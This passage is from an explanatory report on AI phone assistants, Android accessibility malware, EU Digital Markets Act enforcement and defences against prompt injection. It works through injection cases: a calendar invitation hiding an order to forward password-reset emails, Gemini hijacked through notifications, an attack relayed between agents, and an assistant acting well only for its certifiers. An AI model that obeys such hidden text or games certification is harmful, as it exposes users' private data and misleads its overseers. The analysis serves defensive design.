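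Other criminals steal login details by showing a copy of the bank's page, as Apple warned a malicious assistant might. The Hacker News' *Android Malware Targets 182 Banks and Uses AI to Find Victims* (2026) describes Godfather Tech, a toolkit advertised on Telegram that can imitate 182 banks across 56 countries and territories. Once the victim grants accessibility and other permissions, it finds the banking apps on the phone and covers them with fake pages when the victim opens them. It also sends the victim's text messages to a language model to estimate how much money the victim has.

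Some criminals also use AI to operate phones. Arntz (2026) reports in *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs* that the RatHat trojan uses it to find its way around infected devices. The ability to open an app and follow its menus makes an AI agent useful to thieves as well as to the phone's owner.

### How much harm does it cause?

The security company Kaspersky recorded 56% more attacks by Android banking trojans in 2025 than in 2024, according to Profit's *Android Trojan banking malware attacks rise 56% in 2025* (2026). The number of different installation files for these trojans rose by 271%, to 255,090. Such files made up more than half of the 306,070 malicious packages in Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q1 2026. Mobile statistics*. The number had fallen to 93,574 by the second quarter, according to Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Mobile statistics*.

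These totals count files criminals produced, not phones they infected. In the second quarter, one family of trojans made up a growing share of the files but appeared in few attacks, perhaps because its makers were still testing it. The totals also include trojans that work without the accessibility service.

Police figures on losses cover only particular countries. Taiwan's anti-fraud hotline received more than 100 reports of unexplained bank transfers between September and 21 November 2026, with losses of over NT$17.42 million. The police found the trojan on only some of the victims' phones, and in other cases someone had logged in from an unknown device. In Singapore, Stomp's *Android users, beware of malware scams* reported at least 128 cases of Android malware scams since February 2025, with losses of more than S$2.4 million, or almost S$19,000 per case. Few people lost money this way,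 but their losses were far larger than the £785 average for open-banking fraud in the UK.

### Google's restrictions

Google first tried to limit the service through its app store rules. In 2017 it told developers that only apps for people with disabilities could use the service. Developers with other legitimate uses objected, and Google retreated, according to XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service*. In November 2021 Google began requiring developers of newer apps to declare why they needed the service and get approval. Apps that aren't disability tools must also explain how they use data on a separate screen and get the user's consent.

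These rules don't apply to apps that people download from websites. Android 13, released in 2022, therefore added restricted settings, which prevent many such apps from getting the accessibility permission until the user lifts the restriction in another menu. A scammer can talk a victim through lifting the restriction, and criminals also found a technical way around it. In 2023 the security company ThreatFabric described a tool that installed trojans the way an app store installs apps, so Android didn't apply the restriction.

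Android 16 added protections against phone scammers. During a call with someone who isn't in the user's contacts, it blocks the user from granting the accessibility permission, installing an app from outside the store for the first time, or turning off Play Protect, Android's malware scanner (Kleidermacher, 2025, *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025*). A scammer could still send instructions by text message, or ask the victim to hang up and finish the steps alone.

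Google's next change concerned AI agents directly. Since 28 January 2026, its store policy has explicitly banned apps from using the accessibility service to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* still allows automation that follows a fixed rule written by a person, such as silencing the phone when a certain app opens. An assistant that decides for itself how to order groceries would break the policy, even with the user's consent. Verified disability tools are exempt if the autonomous function serves their main purpose.

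Google's *Preview* of the change says autonomous use can alter settings without permission, get around privacy controls and take actions without the user's knowledge. It describes the wording as a clarification of existing rules.

Android 17 restricts accessibility access the most, but only for people who turn on Advanced Protection, an optional mode for journalists, officials and others who want stronger security. The mode removes the accessibility permission from every app that isn't classed as a disability tool and prevents the user from restoring it. Developers set that classification in the app's own files, so they could falsely label a trojan as a screen reader. Google reviews the label for apps in its store, and The Hacker News' *Android Accessibility API Security* (2026) notes that Advanced Protection also blocks installation from unknown sources.

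Other Android 17 protections don't depend on that mode. heise online's *Android* reports that the system hides one-time codes from most apps for three hours and monitors apps for suspicious behaviour, such as changing their icons or misusing the accessibility service.

### Did the restrictions work, and at what cost?

Google seems to have published no figures comparing thefts before and after any of these changes. The fall in banking-trojan files in 2026 isn't good evidence that they reduced theft, because the number of files is a poor measure of the number of victims. Kaspersky also detected fewer mobile attacks of all kinds that quarter, but it linked the decline mainly to phone makers removing malware that was preinstalled on some devices.

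The clearest success came from banks. Since February 2024, Hong Kong's retail banks have restricted access to their apps when they detect suspicious software on a customer's phone. By that autumn they had reported no new cases of malware manipulating banking apps, compared with more than 30 previously, according to the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (2024). This suggests that the app under attack can sometimes protect itself better than the operating system can protect it, although the numbers are small and criminals may have moved to other countries or methods.

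Some trojans still get into Google's app store. In the second quarter of 2026, Kaspersky found a PDF reader there that displayed a fake update and used it to install the Anatsa banking trojan. Another app, Cleanova, downloaded malicious code only if the user had arrived through a source the criminals were interested in, so the store's scanners would not detect it. An assistant could likewise behave well for Google's certifiers and differently for selected users.

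The restrictions disadvantage people with disabilities, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. Google exempts screen readers and similar tools, but only if their primary purpose is to help disabled people. Under its policy, automation apps don't qualify, and neither does a general voice assistant, even if it helps some people with motor impairments. A journalist with limited use of their hands might therefore have to choose between Advanced Protection and an app they use to operate the phone.

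Other users lose functions too. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* tested an app that displays pop-ups around the phone's camera and found that the app could no longer get the permission it needed unless the user turned Advanced Protection off altogether.

### Assistants that didn't ask the apps

China blocks Google's services, so phones there use other app stores, and Google's store policy has little influence on what their assistants do. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute study of six Chinese smartphones. Their AI agents used accessibility permissions to read the screen and operate apps without notifying the user, and could see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones turned the permission off after each task, but others turned it on to book a taxi and left it on, so anyone who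 later hijacked the assistant could use it too.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, took a different route and got access for its Doubao assistant from a phone maker, ZTE. In December 2025, the two companies launched the Nubia M153, a phone on which Doubao could compare prices across shopping apps or book a restaurant. ZTE gave Doubao INJECT_EVENTS, a signature permission that lets software create taps and swipes that an app can't distinguish from a person's. Phone makers usually keep it for their own system components. ByteDance says it uses the permission only with the user's explicit consent, but neither company needed consent from the apps that Doubao operated. Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) reports that most other phone makers had refused to give ByteDance such deep access, partly for competitive reasons and partly over data security.

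Within days, WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, was logging out people who used Doubao to operate it, with a warning about the "login environment" (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025, *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*). Some banking apps also blocked the assistant. WeChat's owner, Tencent, said it had taken no special action and that Doubao might have triggered its existing security controls. ByteDance soon stopped Doubao from operating WeChat and limited what it could do in financial apps and games.

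The banks couldn't tell whether a customer or an assistant was pressing the buttons. Fraud detection depends partly on noticing unusual behaviour, and a trojan that operates the phone could look much like a legitimate agent. Users were worried too, and one posted a video in which a bank balance that Doubao had read on the phone also appeared on other devices logged into Doubao. An industry expert said that the phone sends an image of the screen to ByteDance's servers at each step of a task but that ByteDance doesn't store it. There seem to be no public reports of criminals stealing money through Doubao.

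ByteDance tried again in September 2026 with a second phone and a protocol that lets developers allow or forbid automation for a whole app, a page or a type of action. For the first 30 days, Doubao operated only apps whose developers had agreed. After that, it could start to operate the apps of developers who had said nothing, depending on its assessment of each app's risk, according to 每日经济新闻's *豆包手机二代”落地* (2026).

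When the 30 days ended, 151 apps had refused. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026) lists WeChat, the payment app Alipay, two large banks and the three largest telecom operators among them. People can still use these apps on the phone by hand. Under the Android decision, European apps may have less power to refuse screen automation.

The official list doesn't give the apps' reasons. A manager at a regional bank told reporters that the bank worried about the safety of customers' money, leaks of sensitive data and unclear liability, according to FintecDaily's *豆包手机想替你管钱包，多家银行说“不* (2026). A screenshot can also capture a private message that arrives during the task. These are good reasons for a bank to refuse, because a mistaken transfer is hard to reverse.

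They explain less about DeepSeek and Kimi, two AI apps that compete with Doubao and also refused. Shopping and social apps also have a commercial motive, since they earn less from advertising when an assistant does the browsing. In June 2026, Tencent began letting developers authorise AI to use their services inside WeChat, according to 符 (2026) in *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”*. Tencent may prefer this route because it is safer, because Tencent controls it, or both.

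### Does closing the narrow route open a wider one?

Supporters of Google's position can point out that Google built the accessibility service for a good purpose, yet criminals still abuse it with trojans after nine years of restrictions. As more assistants legitimately ask for such access, criminals will also find it easier to disguise trojans as assistants.

But legitimate apps used the accessibility service because Android offered nothing narrower. CommonsWare's *AccessibilityServices, Play Store Bans, and API Design* (2017) gives the example of swipes on a fingerprint sensor. An app could respond to them only through the accessibility service, even though the swipes revealed nothing sensitive. Its users had to accept alarming warnings and grant a much broader permission than the app needed. XDA Developers noted in 2021 that Google could try again to restrict the service partly because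 many functions now had recommended alternatives. Google's policy requires apps to use a narrower interface where one is sufficient.

A rival AI assistant has no such alternative for operating other apps freely. Google's store policy bans it from doing so through the accessibility service, and Google keeps Android's built-in screen automation for itself. The ban is reasonable on security grounds, but it also lets Google decide whether its competitors can offer this function.

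Narrower interfaces don't stop criminals by themselves, because a trojan can still request the broad accessibility permission. Legitimate developers don't always switch either. Bitwarden still uses the accessibility service, although Android has had a dedicated password-filling function since 2017. Narrower interfaces help more if Google can then block the broad permission for all apps except disability tools, as Advanced Protection does. Fewer users will object to blocking it by default if fewer legitimate apps need it.

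Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that companies can't keep agents out by closing official interfaces, because agents can use the ones made for people. On WebArena, which tests agents on website tasks, the best agents' success rate rose from about 9% in 2023 to 72% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%. Marro and Torr also warn that improvised connections bring security risks. They are right about what agents can do, but Doubao could operate WeChat well and still lost access when WeChat logged out Doubao's users.

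Because Google also controls what Google Play offers, a European who gets an assistant there without the mandate will more often get one that can't operate other apps than one that operates them dangerously. Workarounds are a greater risk with assistants that come from outside the store or that phone makers build in. The accessibility service's record therefore supports offering a narrower interface, but it doesn't show that most rivals would otherwise use the accessibility service.

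### A separate window for the assistant

Android's screen automation is narrower than the accessibility service in that the assistant sees only its own virtual window, not the user's display.

| | Accessibility service | Android's screen automation |
|---|---|---|
| What the software sees | Whatever the user has on the screen | The app it has opened in the virtual window |
| How long it can see it | Until someone turns the service off | While it uses the window |
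| What the user notices | Taps and swipes on their own display | Possibly nothing, unless Android shows the task |

An assistant with the accessibility service can read a doctor's message that arrives while it is ordering groceries, but one confined to the grocery app's window can't. Because Android controls the window, it could also notify an app when an assistant is pressing its buttons, information that banks lacked with Doubao. Android could also keep its own settings out of the window, so that a hijacked assistant couldn't give itself more permissions as the Taiwanese trojan did.

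But the app inside the window is still logged in as the user. A hijacked assistant that opens a banking app there may be able to see the balance and start a transfer. Hidden instructions on a product page are also just as dangerous in a virtual window as on the main display.

Godfather Tech covers the phone with a black screen or a fake update so that the victim doesn't see the criminals at work. A virtual window hides an assistant's background actions without any such trick, so users also need a clear sign that a task is running and an easy way to stop it.

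The window also loses its main advantage if the assistant can see the user's display by other means. An assistant with both screen automation and the live screen view included in ambient data could read whatever the user opens and operate other apps. Those two abilities are most of what makes the accessibility service valuable to a thief.

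## What do the DMA compliance reports show?

Since March 2024, the DMA has required Apple to let iPhone owners in the EU install apps from stores it doesn't run. Apple has also had to give other companies' devices access to functions that its own accessories use. If these changes have harmed users, gatekeepers' annual compliance reports are an obvious place to look for evidence.

### What companies have to disclose

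Article 11 of the DMA requires each gatekeeper to send the Commission an annual compliance report and publish a version without the confidential parts. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Gatekeepers Submit their DMA Compliance Reports*, Apple's report grew from 12 pages in 2024 to 299 in 2026, and Alphabet's from 211 to 225.

The reporting template has a security question, which requires a company to describe what it did to protect integrity, security or privacy, and to explain why this was strictly necessary and why nothing less restrictive would have worked. A company can answer in full without reporting any incidents, because it only has to justify its safeguards. Google answered "Not applicable" in the chapter on combining personal data in its *EU Digital Markets Act (EU DMA) Compliance Report* (2025), apparently because it had made only minor changes that year.

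Apple's 2026 report contains more figures, because the Commission ordered it to publish indicators of how it handles interoperability requests. Apple received 102 requests between 9 May and 31 December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), and reported solutions for 22. Google had received 57 public requests by mid-March 2026 and had released no solutions in response. These numbers measure access, not how many thefts, if any, the new functions led to.

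The number of solutions is disputed. FSFE (2026), a group that campaigns for free software, found that Apple had refused developers access on grounds that contradicted Apple's own documentation. daily.dev's summary of the findings, *Apple keeps challenging its interoperability obligations under the DMA*, reports 56 formal requests and no concrete solutions. The two counts may cover different requests or define a solution differently.

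### Warnings and safeguards

Apple's main security claims about the DMA have been predictions. In December 2024 it warned that companies could "weaponize" the law to get sensitive data, according to MacRumors' *Apple Warns of Privacy Risks in EU's DMA Interoperability Requirements* (2024). Three months later it complained that some companies wanted unencrypted access to users' notifications and details of the Wi-Fi networks those users had joined, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says New EU Interoperability Rules 'Bad for Our Products'* (2025).

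The second complaint is more specific and deserves to be taken seriously, because notifications can contain private messages and one-time codes, and SafeBreach used them to hijack Gemini. But Apple was describing what companies had requested and how they might use it. By December 2025, Apple had made improved notifications available to other companies' devices, so its prediction can now be tested. The European Commission's account of these features mentions no misuse, but does not indicate whether anyone looked for it.

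Google's compliance reports describe safeguards and changes to them. The 2025 report explains the consent screens that let users refuse to have their data combined across Google's services. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google promised in the 2026 report to make sideloading (installing apps from outside the official store) easier. It plans to register some outside app stores so that people can install them from a link, and to show fewer screens before an app gets permission to install others.

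Google made these promises after developers complained that the existing process put customers off. Fewer screens also mean fewer warnings for a scammer to talk a victim through. Judging whether the trade-off is worthwhile requires knowing how often the old screens stopped scams, which Google doesn't seem to have published.

None of these claims measures harm, such as how many people lost money or data through access that the DMA opened.

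### Has malware increased since iPhones got other app stores?

App stores should provide the clearest test of what happens when a closed platform opens. Before the DMA, iPhone owners could download ordinary apps only from Apple's App Store. Epic Games, Aptoide, AltStore PAL and others now run their own iPhone app stores in the EU. Comparing malware rates before and after the change, or between the EU and other regions, would provide direct evidence. Android doesn't allow the same comparison because Google already let people install outside stores.

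The Commission's chapter on app stores contains no figures for malware or fraud, and there seems to be no independent EU count of either that separates the new stores from Apple's own. The Commission also had difficulty obtaining public data on how many people use the new stores. Without that number, researchers couldn't turn a count of incidents into a rate.

In July 2025, Apple shortened the process for installing an outside store. Epic had found that 65% of people who started installing its store gave up before the end. After the change, only 25% did. The European Commission counts this as a success for enforcement, and Epic calls the installation screens deceptive design. But screens that discourage honest customers may also discourage victims of fraud. Apple missed a good opportunity to measure this effect by comparing reports of fraud before and after the change.

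A good safety record would still be limited evidence about AI assistants. Apple itself checks apps from outside its store, a process called notarisation, so the record would support only openness combined with vetting. Apps from the new stores also don't get the deep access to other apps that the Android decision gives assistants.

### What the Commission measured

The European Commission published its first review of the DMA on 28 April 2026 and its 2025 annual report on the law in May. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026) concludes that the DMA "remains fit for purpose" and needs no revision. The law required the Commission to assess whether markets had become fairer and easier to enter, how businesses and users had fared, and whether the rules needed to change, but did not specifically require it to assess security.

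The accompanying staff document has better evidence on how much companies and users have taken up the new openings.

| What the DMA opened | Uptake by early 2026 |
|---|---|
| App stores on iPhones | At least five outside stores; few public figures on users |
| iOS features on request | Solutions for 22 requests |
| Android features on request | No solutions |
| Messaging with WhatsApp | Two new services, BirdyChat and Haiket |
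| Google's search data | No meaningful uptake |
| Choice of browser | Large percentage increases for some smaller browsers |

Uptake has been so low that the lack of known disasters is weak evidence that openness is safe. It is equally weak evidence that openness distributes risk, because most people still depend on the same few products.

Browsers are a partial exception. After Apple and Google began showing people a list of browsers to choose from, the maker of Aloha reported 250% more new users, and Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't measure market share.

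The increase in brands also hasn't brought a variety of browser engines, the components that turn a website's code into a page and that malicious pages often attack. Apple has had to allow other companies' engines on EU iPhones for more than two years, but no browser maker has managed to bring one over under Apple's rules, according to Open Web Advocacy's *The Digital Markets Act Is Delivering Real Wins*. People who switch from Safari to Firefox on an iPhone therefore still use Apple's engine and are exposed to the same flaws in it as Safari users.

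The DMA requires gatekeepers to ask before combining someone's personal data across services. According to European Commission figures, more than 45% of users refuse at some gatekeepers, and in some cases up to 90% do. This is a measured gain in users' control over their data, and it contrasts with the survey Apple cites, in which most people gave AI agents too much access. The results may differ because people lose little by refusing to let a company combine their data, while an assistant can't read their calendar unless they agree.

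### Integrity, security and trust

The Commission set out its view of security arguments in two decisions about Apple on 19 March 2025. One requires Apple to open nine iOS features to other companies' connected devices, such as headphones and watches. The other governs how Apple handles developers' requests for access.

In these decisions, the Commission read Article 6(7) as letting a gatekeeper protect its system's integrity, but not security or privacy as such. The DMA's rule on app stores also lets gatekeepers protect security.

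Suppose a watch maker's app receives a phone's notifications. The app would damage the phone's integrity if it corrupted the notification system. If it instead secretly sold copies of the notifications, the owner would lose privacy, but the phone would still work as designed. On the Commission's reading, Apple apparently couldn't use Article 6(7) to refuse access because of the risk of such sales, and the owner would have to rely on other laws, such as the GDPR.

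An assistant hijacked by a malicious email is closer to the second case. It uses the phone's functions as intended, but for the attacker. A strict reading of "integrity" could therefore exclude one of the most serious risks from AI assistants.

The Commission also rejected a gatekeeper's distrust of outside developers as a reason to restrict their access. In passages quoted by Wolters Kluwer, it reasoned that trust is a subjective judgment that the gatekeeper controls and nobody else can verify. A gatekeeper therefore can't refuse access merely because the developer is another company.

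Sixteen months later, the Android decision allowed Google to certify its competitors. Wolters Kluwer considers most of the conditions Google may set to be questions of trust, though they are labelled differently, and calls the result a "blatant contradiction" of the Apple decisions. It adds that the Commission must treat gatekeepers equally even if AI assistants are riskier than headphones.

The decisions are easier to reconcile if the Commission objected to distrust whose grounds nobody could check. Google has to publish its criteria, and independent certifiers can apply them. But this defence of the decisions works only if Google turns the broad safety conditions into precise tests.

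Apple challenged both decisions in the EU's General Court on 30 May 2025. The Commission's April 2026 review recorded the two appeals but no judgment in either. A ruling on what "integrity" covers could also affect Google's later challenge to the Android decision.

### Apple keeps Siri AI off European iPhones

Apple has also responded to the DMA by withholding a product. Its *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (8 June 2026) announced that the new assistant would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU with that year's software. EU users would get it on Macs and the Vision headset, but not on the Apple Watch, because the watch version needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI.

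Apple says launching Siri AI would oblige it to give any other assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps. It designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let rivals use the same features safely. Apple offered to launch Siri AI while introducing the intermediary over 18 months, and says the Commission rejected this and every other proposal.

The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", since nothing in the DMA bans new products. According to eWeek's *Apple Delays New Siri AI for EU iPhone Users Over DMA Dispute*, he described the 18 months as an exemption that the law doesn't offer. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* reports that he also said Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met the EU's privacy and security standards. So the Commission does consider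 security relevant, and it expects Apple to build secure access for rivals before launching its own assistant.

Apple and the Commission both describe a plan under which Siri AI would have been available before rivals had equal access, but Apple calls it a gradual rollout and the Commission calls it an exemption. It is harder to judge whether the intermediary would have been safe or fair, because Apple's announcement describes it in one sentence.

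Google launched Gemini's Android features without waiting for an agreement and is dealing with the law afterwards, as MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* points out. It has until August 2027 to open most of them, which gives Gemini the kind of head start that Apple was refused. Google took a legal risk, because Article 6(7) already applied and the Commission could still investigate it. But other companies may conclude that launching first works better than asking.

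The exception for Macs is consistent with Apple's explanation. The Commission has designated iOS and iPadOS under the DMA but not macOS, so Apple can offer Siri AI on Macs without opening the same features to rivals. But Apple would make the same choice if it mainly wanted to keep those features exclusive. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) suggests another reason: Siri AI probably wasn't finished, and even the test version lacked many languages.

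Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the dispute by video on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, reported that Siri AI remained blocked. Apple released its major software updates on 14 September. On 2 November, mobiFlip reported that Siri AI was still missing from the EU but called the outlook "optimistic".

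### What happens to choice when a feature is withheld?

Apple has to share only the features that its own products use. So while Siri AI is unavailable in the EU, iPhone owners there have neither Apple's new assistant nor a right to give a rival the same access. This keeps the attack surface smaller and prevents any single assistant from becoming a monoculture on those phones. But it takes the choice away from people who would have accepted the risk.

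The effect across all phones could be the opposite. Until the Android measures take effect, Europeans who want an assistant with deep access to their phone will mostly find it in Gemini, so Apple's absence could strengthen Google's position. The shift is probably small, because few people will change phones for an assistant. Wolters Kluwer reports that competition authorities have found that only 5–8% of users switch between iPhone and Android, though a new tool for moving data between the two could raise that figure.

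Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, notes that people generally carry one phone, so a rival assistant that can't work properly on iPhones can't reach iPhone owners on another device. Scott Morton expects Apple to give in before long because it wants to sell phones with Siri AI to Europeans. How Apple complies will determine whether its partnership with Google needs an investigation. The partnership also matters for security because, if Siri AI arrived and few people chose a rival, most Europeans could end up with one of two assistants, and Apple has refined its models on outputs from Google's.

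### Who writes the record?

Gatekeepers write their compliance reports about duties they oppose. Meta and Apple both used their 2025 reports to criticise the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *Meta and Apple criticise European Commission’s approach* (2025). Apple has also called for the DMA's repeal. Its chief compliance officer, Kyle Andeer, told a workshop that lawmakers hadn't meant the Commission's DMA teams to be "the final arbiters of user safety and security". The Coalition for App Fairness, which campaigns against Apple's control of apps, quotes this remark in its *DMA Health Check* (2026) and presents it as defiance. Andeer's point still deserves an answer, because the DMA's purpose is fair competition, and judging whether an interface is safe requires different expertise.

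In its announcement about Siri AI, Apple cited researchers who had shown that attackers can hijack AI systems, but it did not cite a theft that had resulted from the DMA. Given its opposition, Apple would gain from publicising such a theft, so the omission is some evidence that it knew of no serious one. This evidence is weak because Apple may not see what happens to data after another company receives it.

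The Commission was reviewing a law that it enforces, and several of its success stories come from companies that benefit from the DMA, including Epic and the browser makers. It also expects forthcoming guidance on data transfers to stop gatekeepers from using "fallacious privacy and security arguments". Some of those arguments are probably fallacious, but a regulator that expects them to be has less reason to look for harm.

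Outsiders could correct for both biases if they had the data, but the Android decision will routinely give them only Google's final report on each feature. The draft would have opened the other progress reports too. Wolters Kluwer compares the draft's approach to a fire alarm, because rivals and researchers who read the reports could alert the Commission to problems. The final version is more like a police patrol, in which the Commission has to find the problems itself. Each final report will presumably appear around the time Google finishes the feature, before many people have used it with a rival assistant. Any later thefts or hijackings are more likely to appear in the half-yearly reports, but Google has to produce a publishable version of those only if the Commission asks.

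## Which conditions of access reduce the risk?

Google has to write its terms for certifying assistants with almost no record of past harm to guide it. One way to compare possible terms is to consider what the same attack could do under each.

Suppose the colleague sends a calendar invitation to move Thursday's meeting to Friday. The invitation includes an agenda copied from a web page, and the page's author had hidden a line in the agenda telling AI assistants to forward recent password-reset emails to a stranger. The user asks a rival assistant to rearrange the meeting, and its model treats the hidden line as a genuine instruction.

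### The same invitation under four designs

With raw access, the user's consent is the only check. Once the user taps "allow", the assistant can read the screen, search email and press buttons in other apps.

With narrow interfaces, Android offers the assistant separate actions, such as "read this invitation", "list free times on Friday" and "reply to the organiser". The user allows only the actions needed for the request, so the assistant cannot search the mailbox.

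With certification, Google or another body examines the assistant and its developer before either design gives it access.

Apple proposed a different arrangement in its response to the April draft. An outside assistant would send a request in ordinary language to a "trusted OS agent", an AI agent built into the operating system. That agent would read the private data, limit what it passed back, check the proposed action and ask the user to confirm it where appropriate. It could also block access to particularly sensitive screens entirely. Users would have equivalent ways to call up rival assistants, whose developers wouldn't have to build their own tools for operating the phone. Apple later offered a version of this, the Trusted System Agent, in its dispute over Siri AI.

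| Design | What the attacker can still reach | Who can shut out a rival | What happens if the party in control fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw access after consent | Everything the user allowed, including the mailbox | Only the user | A user who falls for a scam has no other protection |
| Narrow interfaces | The calendar and the reply to the colleague | Whoever defines or offers the tasks | A flaw in Android's interface exposes users of every assistant |
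| Certification | Everything the assistant's permissions cover, if the attack works | The certifier | Dangerous assistants get in, but the certifier holds no private messages |
| Operating-system agent | Whatever the system's agent agrees to fetch or do | The platform owner | A single hijacked agent can misuse the data of every assistant's users |

Certification and narrow interfaces reduce different risks. Certification can keep out thieves and careless developers, and a well-tested assistant is less likely to follow instructions hidden in what it reads. But certification doesn't limit the damage if the assistant follows them anyway. A narrow interface limits the damage even when the model fails, but an assistant that can only access the calendar can still send its developer every appointment it reads.

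The Android decision combines several of these designs. An agent that calls a task in the Calendar app has narrow access with certification, while an agent that uses the live view of the screen has close to raw access.

Apple's proposal gives outside companies the least data, but it also brings back the monoculture, because the same agent would read everyone's invitations even if people could choose between ten assistants. Google's own assistant has already followed instructions hidden in invitations and notifications, so a platform owner can't assume that its agent will resist them.

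### Limiting an assistant that has been deceived

CaMeL, a 2025 design, keeps untrusted content away from the part of the system that chooses actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL uses two language models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program. For the meeting, the program might read the invitation, extract the new time, check the calendar and reply to the colleague. The other model reads the invitation but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program.

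The hidden line reaches only the model without tools, so it can't add a step that searches for password emails. It can still corrupt what that model returns, such as the new time or the text of the reply. CaMeL's software therefore tracks where each piece of data came from and applies security rules before each action. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who changes a recipient's address, which these rules can catch.

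Permissions can also be limited to a single task. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025) proposes this for phone agents that might read a malicious instruction such as "Forward this email". For example, an agent would get access to the calendar and the right to send a reply, and would lose both when it finished the task.

Such a permission reduces the risk much more when it is specific. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested defences against attacks that tamper with the user's task. Rules about which tools an agent could use blocked none of the harmful actions, and only rules about an action's details blocked any. A rule that lets the assistant write only to the colleague would prevent the theft, but a rule that lets it send any email would not, because the assistant needs to send an email to answer the colleague.

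When a serious action on the phone needs the user's approval, the operating system should write the request itself and show the real recipient and attachment. A deceived assistant might describe stolen emails as "meeting notes" if it wrote the request.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) combines several of these limits in a digitally signed authorisation. The authorisation lists the tools an agent may use, the values it may enter, how often it may act and when the permission expires. It also marks each kind of action as automatic, subject to confirmation or forbidden. Software between the agent and its tools blocks anything not on the list, without using a language model to decide. An agent that delegates part of a task cannot pass on more powers than it has.

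The software also keeps a log in which each record contains a code calculated from the one before, so later changes are detectable. Racioppi acknowledges that none of this prevents an attacker from using everything the authorisation permits. The system is still under construction and has no test results.

Checking actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining them. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) warns that a series of permitted actions can break a rule that none of them breaks alone. An assistant might have permission to read email and edit shared calendar events. If it copies a password link from an email into an event that a stranger can see, it has sent the link without using the "send" command.

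### What did these limits cost in tests?

A defence that blocks every action would stop every attack, so researchers also measure how many ordinary tasks an agent can still complete. The results vary widely.

*ActGov* (2026) describes software that checks each proposed action against a set of rules. With this software, attacks in AgentDyn, a test with changing tasks, succeeded at most 0.7% of the time on any of four models. When not under attack, the Qwen3.6-Flash agent completed 66.7% of tasks with or without the defence. Under attack, it completed 58.6% with the defence and 65.0% without. CaMeL and a similar system, ACE, also stopped most attacks but reduced the agent's usefulness much more. CaMeL probably did so because it plans before reading the content, and the content sometimes changes what the task requires.

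*INFUSE* (2026) found much less benefit when it adapted CaMeL's main idea and another system, Progent, to agents that type commands into a computer. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut the number of tasks completed by 64–75% on three of the four models with usefulness results. Both adaptations were simplified, so these results don't show that the original systems fail.

The kind of action may explain part of the difference. Software can check the recipient of a request to send an email, but a typed command can do almost anything, so it is harder to write a rule that blocks theft and allows normal work. Screen automation on a phone has a similar problem, because the position of a tap doesn't show who will receive what. If this explanation is right, these defences will protect Android's structured tasks better than its screen automation.

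Adding a filter that removes suspicious text before the agent acts takes fewer resources. *Beyond Instruction Override* reports that one filter fully removed 53–60% of the malicious passages in its tests and deleted legitimate results in only 1–5% of runs. Such a filter is useful as an extra layer, but it misses too many malicious passages to be the only defense.

### When one agent passes the attack to another

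Apple's design depends on agents making requests of other agents, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found a weakness in that arrangement. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the information to an outside address.

The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both ignored the instruction. But the coordinating agent included the database's text in its request to a third agent that handled messages. The third agent treated the entire request as a command from its user, so it sent the summary to Julie and emailed a copy to the attacker.

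A rival assistant could make the same mistake with the invitation. If it copied part of the agenda into its request to the operating-system agent, the hidden line would look like something the user wanted. According to Lotfi and Karim, this is hard to detect in current systems because an agent can often identify which agent contacted it but not who originally requested the task.

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose sending trusted instructions and untrusted data separately, so that the receiving agent can distinguish them. In their test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with each agent protected individually and 0.0% with separate channels. The agents completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

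On a phone, this works only if the rival labels its data honestly and correctly. The platform could instead record the user's own words and check each request against them. But Google or Apple would then see what people ask a competitor to do, which is commercially valuable.

A platform could also leave final decisions on permissions to a component separate from its own agent. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes Aura, a research design for phones with a powerful system agent, a confined agent for each app, and a separate component that decides on permissions. If that component followed fixed rules, it could refuse a harmful action even after an attacker had deceived the system agent.

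No design of this kind controls what happens outside the phone. *AgentKernel* (2026) notes that even a strict system can't enforce its rules on the memory and model calls of agents that run elsewhere. Once Apple's agent has given a rival the user's appointments, only the rival's security and the law protect that data.

### Who should decide which assistants get in?

Kleidermacher and Liderman welcome outside experts' assessments but want Google and phone makers to have the final say on approval, suspension and revocation. They argue that these companies have the best information about attacks on Android and are directly accountable to users. Apple made a similar case against the April draft, which would have required neutral third parties to carry out any verification. Apple asked whether the independent body, the developer or the platform would be responsible if that body approved a harmful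 app.

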